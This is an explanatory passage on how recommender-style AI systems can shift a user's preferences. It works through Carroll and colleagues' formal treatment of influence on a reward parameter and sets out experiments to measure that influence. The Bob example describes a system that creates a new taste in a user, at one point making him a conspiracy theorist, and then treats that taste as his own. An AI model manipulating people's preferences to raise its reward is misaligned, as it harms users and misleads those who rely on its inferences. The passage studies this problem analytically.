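Suppose the system assumes that Bob's preference is fixed and infers it from his reactions. After ten steps it has recorded one reaction of −100 and nine of +100, for an average of 80. The first reaction looks like a mistake, or like a reaction from before Bob knew what he enjoyed. With every step the system becomes more confident that Bob had this taste all along, although the system created it. Discounting old data would make this worse, because the only reaction that reflects his original preference would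 lose weight first.

Modelling this mistake requires a θ that is hidden from the AI, as in an assistance POMDP, but that the AI's actions can still affect. Carroll and colleagues do not assume that θ is hidden. Their definition gives a rule for how θ changes but not for what the AI observes about it. They ask whether Bob's evaluation before or after the change should count, not how a system could infer either one.

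Even a system that correctly inferred how it had changed Bob would still have an incentive to change him if it maximised his reactions at the time. If it instead served only his initial preference, and he was already a conspiracy theorist when it learned that preference, it would keep him one even if he later began to lose interest. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find that each either permits undesirable influence or makes the system too cautious. The most cautious objective allows only policies that every version of the person would consider at least as good as inaction, and in Bob's case the only such policy is inaction itself.

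To find out whether an assistant is changing its users' preferences, developers would need to know how those preferences would develop without it. Carroll and colleagues define influence as the difference between how the reward parameter θ evolves under the AI's policy and how it would evolve if the AI did nothing. Developers could estimate the average effect on choices by randomly assigning some users to receive reports by default and letting others choose for themselves. If 70% of the first group and 40% of the second chose reports a month later, when both groups had a free choice, the default would have raised the share by 30 percentage points. But users in the first group might have come to value detail more, or they might have discovered that reports were more useful than they had thought, so the experiment would not show whether the assistant had changed θ.
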